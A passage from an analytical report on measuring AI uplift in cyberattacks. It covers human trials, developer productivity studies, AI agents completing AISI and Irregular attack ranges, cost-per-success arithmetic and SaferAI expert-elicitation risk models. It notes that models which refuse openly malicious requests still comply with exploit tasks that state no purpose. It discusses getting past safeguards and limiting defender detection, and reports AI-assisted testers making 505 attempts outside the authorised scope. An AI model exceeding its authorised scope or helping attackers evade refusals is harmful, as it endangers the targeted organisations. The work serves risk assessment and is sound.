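Comparing the best performers can also mislead, because the best result in a group depends partly on the group's size. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Hack The Box found in August that AI-assisted teams were faster but the top human team solved more challenges. The highest individual score in Yu and colleagues' trial, 158, also came from someone without AI. But in a contest with 958 human teams and 120 AI-assisted ones, the top team would be human 89% of the time even if AI made no difference.

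### Measuring programmers' output

There is much more data on programming than on hacking, because software projects record every change to their code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials involving 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an early AI code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks (95% interval about 6% to 46%), and less experienced developers gained more.

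METR (2026) describes two trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). This result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much.

The second trial began in August 2025 and included 57 developers. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the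 same reason. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made the problem worse.

Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and has no effect on the rest, saving 20% of the developer's total time. If the developer keeps 20 of those 40 tasks out of a trial, the trial will show a saving of only 12.5%. Trials of hacking could develop the same problem as hackers come to rely on AI.

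Studies of company records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests (proposed code changes). The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

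Something other than AI could have caused part of this increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. By this method, AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when people started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The method also subtracts any benefit of AI that reached everyone at once, so He and colleagues put the true multiplier between about 1.5 and 2.09.

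The lower end of that range is uncertain because nobody randomly assigned the tools. Two other statistical methods gave average gains from adopting AI of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate a benefit that grows with use. But productive developers may use AI more, which would make heavy use look more effective than it is.

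The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though the number of reversals grew with the total number of changes. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about hidden faults, because the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%.

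### From code to finished software

A pull request is still only a step toward finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, through to the release of finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Using earlier developers made it less likely that people in the comparison group were privately using AI.

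The gains from using all three generations of tools, from code completion to agents that work unattended, were much smaller at the later stages:

| Stage | Output with AI ÷ output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The doubling of pull requests that He and colleagues reported fits this pattern, since pull requests come between commits and releases.

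Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as reviewing and testing. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by g and the new effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

(w·g^r + 1 − w)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Here w is the percentage by which the next stage's output grows when the previous stage's output grows by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily extra output from one stage can make up for a shortage of effort at the next. Demirer and colleagues estimated s at 0.25, a low value that makes r equal to −3.

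If w is 0.5 and AI multiplies the output of one stage by 2.8, the next stage's output rises by 24%. Even if AI made the first stage's output unlimited, the next stage's output would rise by only 26%, because the same people would have the same amount of time to deal with it. A better model would make almost no further difference unless it also helped with the later stage.

Finished software may still go unused. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total usage. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

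### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

Benchmarks usually measure an early stage of this process. On SWE-Bench Verified, a model solves a problem if its code passes automated tests, but in a real project a maintainer would also have to accept it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

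The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automated tests.

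Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's standards. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and newer models might also do better.

In one comparison from the study, the score gap between two models overstated the practical difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, a gap of about nine percentage points. But the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus's changes, because most of its gains were on problems where its code now passed the tests but was still too poorly written to accept.

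### How much of this applies to attackers?

An attacker has less reason than a maintainer to care about badly written code, because nobody has to maintain an exploit for years or hold it to a project's standards. A program that works on 5% of computers would be useless as a commercial product, but a criminal who tried it on 1,000 computers could break into 50. For this kind of attack, the automated test may be a better guide than the maintainers' decision, and Opus's nine-point lead could matter more than it did to the maintainers.

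A failed attempt is a bigger setback for someone attacking a single well-defended organisation, because it may alert the defenders. In Yu and colleagues' trial, people with AI made 505 attempts to test computers or networks outside the authorised scope, compared with 8 by people without AI. Four participants made most of the 505. Criminals have no authorised scope, but unnecessary activity gives defenders more chances to notice an attack.

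Some evidence suggests that real attackers make mistakes when they rely on AI. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, has seen many such mistakes and little sign of greater sophistication. This evidence may be skewed, since researchers are more likely to see attacks that go wrong than attacks nobody detects.

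An eight-hour trial may underestimate how much AI would help a gang that uses it every day, because He and colleagues found that most of the benefit came as developers used AI more. The trial could also overestimate the benefit if real targets are harder than the practice ones.

Attackers can skip code review, but they have other bottlenecks. Suppose a ransomware gang spends 20 hours breaking into a company and 80 hours on everything else, including finding valuable data and negotiating payment. If AI makes the break-in ten times as fast, the whole attack takes 82 hours, and the gang can carry out only 22% more attacks in the same time. Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring uplift on the bottlenecks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks. In Yu and colleagues' trial, getting into the internal network was a bottleneck. All 40 participants broke into the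 outer network, but only three of the 20 without AI got any further.

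## Tests of models acting alone in simulated attacks

When Claude Code solved RAND's challenges, the people running it only supplied a goal and dealt with hung processes. In a trial of people with and without such an agent, the participants' skill would have little effect on the results of those who had it. If the agent completes an attack 90% of the time without help, a novice and a trained analyst who only start it will both succeed 90% of the time. The measured uplift for each would then depend only on how often they could succeed without the agent.

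Testers therefore run the model alone and report how often it completes the attack, how much each success costs and how much human help it needed. Help is the hardest to measure, because one hint from an expert can be worth more than many restarts. AISI avoids this problem by allowing no help, but its tests then leave out attackers who would steer the model. Steering may matter, since in the penetration-testing trial most of the people working with an agent got into the internal network, while the agent alone did not.

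### An attack with ten steps

Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same chance p of completing each one, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing the attack is p¹⁰. Raising p from 89% to 99% lifts the completion rate from 31% to 90%, which adds about 593 successes per thousand attempts. Raising p from 50% to 60% is also a gain of ten percentage points on every step, but it lifts the completion rate from 0.1% to 0.6%, which adds about five. The second improvement is larger as a ratio, though, because it multiplies successes by about six, compared with about three for the first.

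This arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden to testers who look only at completed attacks. If a model's chance of completing each step rises gradually from 50%, it completes fewer than one attack in ten until that chance reaches 79%. It completes half at 93% and nine in ten at 99%.

The steps of a real attack differ in difficulty. If a model has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of nine steps and a 50% chance at the tenth, it completes 46% of attacks. Raising the weak step to 60% brings that to 55%, while making the other nine perfect brings it only to 50%. An average score over all ten steps would not show which improvement had happened.

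### Dependent steps and second tries

The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose a model succeeds at 99% of steps on half of all networks and 79% on the other half, an average of 89%. It then completes 90% of ten-step attacks on the first half and 9% on the second, an average of 50%. If every step were independent, an 89% success rate per step would give a completion rate of only 31%. When successes cluster on some networks, multiplying the average step scores therefore underestimates the completion rate.

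Accumulated errors have the opposite effect. A tester who tries each step separately might measure a 99% success rate on each and predict that the model will complete 90% of ten-step attacks. If earlier mistakes lower the success rate by one percentage point at each later step, from 99% on the first to 90% on the tenth, the model will complete only 57%.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a private set of multi-stage attack scenarios, reports that models that do well on single tasks often fail to put them in order or to recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate risk, but if these tests hide failures, they should make a model look more dangerous than it is. They can still underestimate an improvement, because single-task scores near 100% have little room to rise, while success on whole attacks can keep increasing.

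Retries change the picture again. The table shows the completion rate for the ten-step attack if the model can try each step once, twice or three times, and each try is independent:

| Chance per try | One try | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% | 26% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 17% | 52% |
| 89% | 31% | 89% | 99% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With three tries, the gain from 50% to 60% adds about 25 points to the completion rate, while the gain from 89% to 99% adds about one point. So the same improvement in a model can matter a lot or very little, depending on how many mistakes the target allows. Retries help less when the same failure keeps recurring.

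Defenders limit retries. Suppose the model may keep trying, but defenders notice each failed try with probability d and then stop the attack. Each try ends in success, in discovery or in an unnoticed failure that leads to another try, so the chance of eventually completing a step is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With no defenders, d is zero, and even a 50% model completes every step if it has enough time. If defenders notice one failure in ten, a 50% model completes 39% of ten-step attacks and a 99% model completes 99%. If they notice half of all failures, those rates fall to 1.7% and 95%. An undefended test with generous limits may therefore make two models look equal even though one would be far more dangerous to a defended network.

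### Contest problems and exploits

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of test matters even before anyone tests a whole attack. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 9 points on capture-the-flag problems and by 17 points on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test:

| Model | Capture-the-flag problems | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
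| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |

Exploit-building does not always separate models more sharply, as the next two rows show. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 22 points on the contest problems but by less than 3 on ExploitBench. Someone who saw only the contest scores would think Opus was much closer to GLM-5.2 than to GPT-5.5, while the exploit scores alone would put it much closer to GPT-5.5.

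The contest gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus is about 2.2 times its standard error, if we treat the two scores as independent. The exploit gap is nearly 12 times its standard error. But CAISI's standard errors for the exploit scores, about one point each, are too small to account for how the scores might differ on flaws outside the 41 in the benchmark.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which state no such purpose. An attacker who assigns the work without explaining its purpose may never trigger a refusal. A low compliance rate on openly malicious requests is therefore poor evidence that an autonomous agent is safe.

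### Was the jump in Mythos Preview overstated?

Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview because it considered the model very capable at hacking. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 had scored about as well on many tests and that GPT-5.5's public release had caused no catastrophe. In June 2026, Epoch AI examined the dispute using its cyber index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

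The intervals overlap, so the index alone leaves some doubt about how far Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5. Epoch AI still judged Mythos Preview much better at building exploits, and gave two reasons why many people had missed this. Some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of the model, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The difference appeared on harder benchmarks, such as ExploitBench.

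The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%. ExploitGym, another of the new benchmarks, tests models on 898 security flaws, but its makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of exploit the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that scored 60% would have almost no room to improve on this test, even though its score would suggest a 40% failure rate.

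Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws, which is a separate skill from exploiting them. An attacker needs both skills unless someone else has already published the flaw. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code. Companies using Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but they had up to $100 million in free computing credits, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

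Epoch AI concluded that the jump was real for exploits but uncertain for discovery, where Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in judging which flaws were real and serious than in finding them. That seems right given the evidence from June. It means that a single cyber score built mostly from exploit tests would overstate how much the model added for someone whose main difficulty was finding a flaw.

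### From single tasks to complete attacks

OpenAI's 2026 models are a real case of the threshold effect. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. On two sets of single tasks, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% and from 85% to 100%. On the multi-stage scenarios of CyScenarioBench, it rose from 27% to 59%. If each scenario consisted of ten independent, equally difficult steps, a rise in the success rate per step from 88% to 95% would produce that change. Nobody has shown that the scenarios have this structure, but the example shows that a 32-point gain on whole attacks does not require a 32-point gain in any particular skill.

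A third set of single tasks measured evasion, and the models scored nearly the same, 51% and 52%. Evasion matters most on networks with defenders, so the larger gains may not carry over to such networks.

Irregular also tested both models on current software and hardware with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra met the objective in 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the labels predicted Sol's results poorly, since it did slightly better on the "hard" challenges (17%) than on the "easy" ones (14%). Neither model solved any challenge in "elite", the group with the highest predicted difficulty.

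Even the lower total is not reassuring, because every solved challenge is a break-in to a product that people use. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that Sol found. Sol therefore added a good deal compared with having no model, but little on the most serious findings compared with GPT-5.5.

### AISI's cyber ranges

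The Last Ones is a simulated attack across about 20 machines in which the model has to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, so a model that stops partway can get partial credit.

In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, this difference could easily be luck. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview before its release and got weaker results.

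AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately built route through it. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to test whether a model could find one anyway. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

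AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the outcome for three models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the number of runs and their typical time and cost:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
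| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 76% (Wilson interval), so the model might still fail sometimes even though it succeeded in every completed run.

The jump from completing no attempts at Zero Energy to completing all of them may reflect a new kind of ability, but it could also be a threshold effect, in which a smaller improvement at each step produces a large change in the final score. Suppose the range were ten independent steps and each model had twelve attempts. A model with an 80% chance of passing each step would complete 11% of its attempts on average and would fail all twelve about a quarter of the time. A model with a 99% chance would complete 90% on average and would succeed in all twelve about 30%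 of the time. Because the scores fit both explanations, the better evidence for a new ability is AISI's report that both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) relays AISI's caution that Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the limit AISI sets on its narrow tasks, so a typical successful run would have counted as a failure under that limit.

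### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards on and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network and no person or AI responded to incidents. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given an alert team many chances to notice the attack. The test cannot show how many, or whether the model would have behaved more quietly if it had expected a team to be watching.

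A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. If a model starting from outside gained that foothold only half the time, its completion rate would be about half as high. The error matters less for the comparison between models, provided that Sol had the same head start and still failed. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

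Other simplifications made the attack easier in some ways and harder in others. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, which probably made the attack easier. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer possible ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve it. This fairly describes the models' ability on this network. But real networks can have defenders, which this one lacked, and they could easily hinder the models more than those improvements would help.

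The conclusions also depend on what testers mean by "hardened". OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as Critical if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI regards the Zero Energy results as support for rating both Astra models Critical under the second condition. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy was better protected than earlier ranges but less protected than the most secure real systems. AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones.

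### The price of a successful attack

An attacker who can try again pays for the failures as well as the successes. If attempts are independent,

expected cost per success = average cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

Calculating a model's cost per success requires both its price and its benchmark score. A model that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $400 per success, more than a model that costs $168 per attempt and always succeeds. If a model never succeeds, its cost per success is undefined, however little each attempt costs.

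Published figures often cover only the runs that worked. AISI compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. These comparisons leave out every task that either model sometimes failed, and a low price doesn't help an attacker if the model can't finish the attack. AISI found that DeepSeek made much less progress than Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones.

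Irregular similarly found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than Sol's, assuming the same price per token. But Astra failed on most of the challenges, and an attacker who did not know in advance which targets were vulnerable would also pay for the failed runs.

Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so failures don't affect the comparison and the completion rates are the same. The range was saturated for these models the first time AISI used it. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% lower than the older model's, and its median time was 64% lower. If the average costs were close to the medians, $10,000 would pay for 59 attacks with the newer model and 23 with the older one. Two models with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how many attempts an attacker can afford, provided the attacker is limited by money for computing.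 GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but an attacker could not count on repeating that.

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours, which allows a rough cost comparison. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, the expert would cost $2,000. If a model succeeded in half its attempts and each attempt cost $85, each success would cost $170, a saving of more than 90%. Thesis9 points out that the five months of human work on Zero Energy, which some coverage contrasted with the model's five hours, went into building the network, not attacking it. To calculate a saving from the $168 cost, an assessor would need to know how long a skilled team takes to break into the same network and how many such teams are for hire.

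## Expert estimates and quantitative risk models

A simulated attack shows what a model can do on one network. To judge the risk, an assessor also needs to know how much more often real criminals would succeed with the model, which nobody can measure by experiment. Some researchers therefore use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numerical estimates and how uncertain they are about each one. The specialists look at a benchmark task, suppose a model can solve it, and estimate an attacker's chance of success with that model's help. Repeating this for harder tasks produces a curve that converts benchmark scores into probabilities of a successful attack.

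SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, tried this in early 2025 for one step of an attack. In the scenario used in its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a criminal group has already deceived someone at a large company and must now develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that such a group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI. SaferAI gave the experts this baseline and showed them five Cybench challenges, with first-solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each challenge, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from an AI model that could solve that challenge but none harder. They had 15 minutes per challenge to make their estimates, discuss them and revise them.

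SaferAI reported that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that had saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The raw estimates, which SaferAI also published, show how few people these ranges depend on. Nine experts took part, but two left halfway through, and SaferAI excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two separate groups, which came to very different conclusions. These are the averages of their revised estimates:

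| First-solve time of the hardest challenge solved | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

For the hardest challenge, nobody's estimate was close to the overall average of 58%. The three remaining members of Group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two remaining members of Group B both gave 38%. If two people from Group A and three from Group B had stayed to the end, the average would have been about 51%.

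Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them greatly. Group B thought that contest challenges are isolated problems, whereas real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to get good results from a model. The groups disagreed about what the scores mean, so more precise scores would not settle the disagreement. SaferAI concluded that building more contest challenges would not help either, and recommended tests that are closer to real attacks, such as human uplift studies.

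The groups' discussions may have widened the split. Before giving final estimates, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had given them reason to think less about a task's difficulty and more about whether it resembled a real network.

The disagreement greatly affects how to interpret a gap between two models. Suppose the hardest challenge one model can solve has a first-solve time of two hours, and the hardest the other can solve has a first-solve time of four hours. If nothing else about the attack changes, expected harm rises in proportion to the chance of success at this step. The better model would then raise expected harm by 50% under Group A's estimates and by 10% under Group B's.

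First-solve times were also an imperfect guide to how worrying a challenge was. The average estimate hardly changed between the 42-minute challenge and the two-hour one. One expert lowered an estimate from 45% to 40% because the longer challenge seemed more tedious and required less creativity. Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimates with each challenge because SaferAI presented them in order of difficulty.

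### From one step to nine kinds of attack

SaferAI's next study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modeled whole attacks in nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to an intelligence service that steals secrets. Two scenarios involve ransomware, one against small companies and one against large ones, and another two involve sabotage of small and large infrastructure. Comparing the scenarios in each pair might show whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets.

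For each scenario, Murray and colleagues calculated expected annual damage in dollars from the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, they divided the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. They generally kept only the stages where failure would stop the whole attack. The overall chance of success is then

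P(success | B) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here s₁ to sₙ stand for success at stages 1 to n, and B is the hardest benchmark task the AI can solve. The vertical bar means "given", so P(s₂ | s₁, B) is the chance of completing the second stage given that the first succeeded and the attacker has an AI of that ability. If an attacker can try two independent methods at one stage and needs only one to work, the chance of completing that stage is the sum of the two methods' chances minus their product. For example, methods with 30% and 20% chances of working give a 44% chance of completing the stage.

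The baseline describes attackers with no AI, or with AI that could not solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. Murray and colleagues estimated this baseline from police, government and industry data, mostly from the previous two or three years, and one expert reviewed each scenario.

They then considered 24 benchmarks for representing AI ability and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers linked each quantity in the risk model to one of the two benchmarks and chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. Cybench has first-solve times, but BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so an AI model ranked its tasks and a human expert checked part of the ranking.

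Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 questions. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They answered again after a discussion led by superforecasters.

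Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too much of the experts' time, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the other eight. Murray and colleagues prompted it to answer as five imaginary experts with different specialities. A human expert checked all its estimates for implausible ones.

The final step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which combines uncertain estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from them. In each round, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for annual damage. The spread of these figures shows how widely the damage could vary.

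Using one expert's answers at a time preserves disagreements that mixing would partly average away. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles both the number of attackers and the damage per attack, while another thinks it multiplies each by ten. Their answers imply 4 times and 100 times the baseline harm, for an average of 52 times. If the computer instead picked an expert at random for each answer, the average would be 36 times.

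### Which risks rose

The best AI of late 2025 raised estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The leading models then solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. A hypothetical AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks raised estimated risk considerably further. This hypothetical AI is probably the better guide to the strongest models of late 2026, since GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated network in every finished run.

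The AI of 2025 raised estimated risk the most for amateur phishing. The simulated experts expected it to help criminals research their victims and write personalized emails. Neither benchmark tests deception, so here the scores are only a rough sign of general ability.

No single factor explained most of the added risk across the scenarios. Attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought more frequent attacks would raise the risk of arrest. In the estimates, AI also did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers who targeted small companies but had little effect on the number who targeted large ones.

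Estimated risk fell below the baseline in two scenarios, espionage by a highly capable state and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues explain that the simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time could mislead attackers or get in their way. The experts expected a highly capable state to limit such problems, but small reductions in several factors multiply into a larger reduction in risk. If all four factors fall by 5%, expected harm falls by 19%.

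The other reason is a statistical effect of the ranges the simulated experts gave. For quantities such as damage, the model calculates the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.1 million to $20 million. The mean is about $4 million because of the small chance of a very expensive attack. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but narrows the range to between $0.6 million and $3 million, the mean falls to $1.4 million. The estimated risk drops by about two thirds, even though the expert thinks a typical attack would do more damage.

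Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the two falls are weak evidence that AI made those attacks less dangerous. These ranges may also have made some rises in other scenarios look too small.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results could still help with relative questions, such as which defences to strengthen first. That seems reasonable for comparing the stages of one attack, but it is riskier for comparing scenarios, because an apparent difference between scenarios might come from how Claude answered the questions.

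### How closely simulated experts matched people

Both the human and the simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario for small companies, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%.

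Differences of this size matter more once the model multiplies the estimates together. If all three quantities were 70% lower, expected harm would be 97% lower even with identical probabilities. Smaller differences also compound. If seven probabilities were each 6% lower, the overall chance of success would be 35% lower. Human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

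Even if the simulated estimates matched people's, both could be wrong. Some of the simulated answers were also inconsistent with each other. Claude sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions said that this AI could also solve all the easier ones.

The human experts' estimates had problems too. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. A few very high estimates also raised the mean of the experts' distribution above at least three quarters of its values.

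### Where the model could go wrong

The baseline is uncertain because criminals rarely disclose failed attacks and victims often don't report being attacked. An error in the baseline may distort a comparison between two AI models less than it distorts an estimate of total harm. If there are twice as many attackers as the risk model assumes, expected harm doubles with either AI model, and the ratio between the two harms stays the same. The method works less well for attacks that nobody currently attempts, because multiplying a baseline of zero gives zero.

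The risk model also assumes that defenders do nothing new. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. The assumption may hold for a few months after an AI model's release, but it is a poor one for forecasting annual damage over several years. If AI doubles an attack's chance of success and new defences then halve it, the risk returns to its original level, but the risk model would still show a doubling.

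Another assumption is that attackers can use everything the AI is able to do. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That factor should apply only to the added harm, because attackers who fail to get access can still use their old methods:

expected harm = baseline + access × (harm with full access − baseline)

Suppose a scenario causes $10 million of damage a year without AI and $25 million with full access to it. If 40% of attackers get past a closed model's safeguards, the expected damage is $16 million a year. With an open-weight model that has the same benchmark scores, it might be close to $25 million.

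The order of task difficulty also varies between models, but the method describes an AI by the hardest task it can solve and assumes it can solve every easier one. If a model solves a four-hour challenge but fails several one-hour ones, someone has to decide which level to assign it.

The same simplification means that the risk estimate and the benchmark score can change by very different amounts. If a model can already solve a two-hour challenge on Cybench, solving four more that take under two hours adds ten percentage points to its score but leaves the estimate unchanged. Solving a single four-hour challenge would raise the average estimate in SaferAI's pilot from 35% to 48%, although it adds only 2.5 points to the score. The estimates also depend on the choice of benchmark. In the later study, the experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench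 than on Cybench, perhaps because BountyBench seemed more realistic or because its tasks covered a wider range of difficulty.

### Forecasts of epidemics

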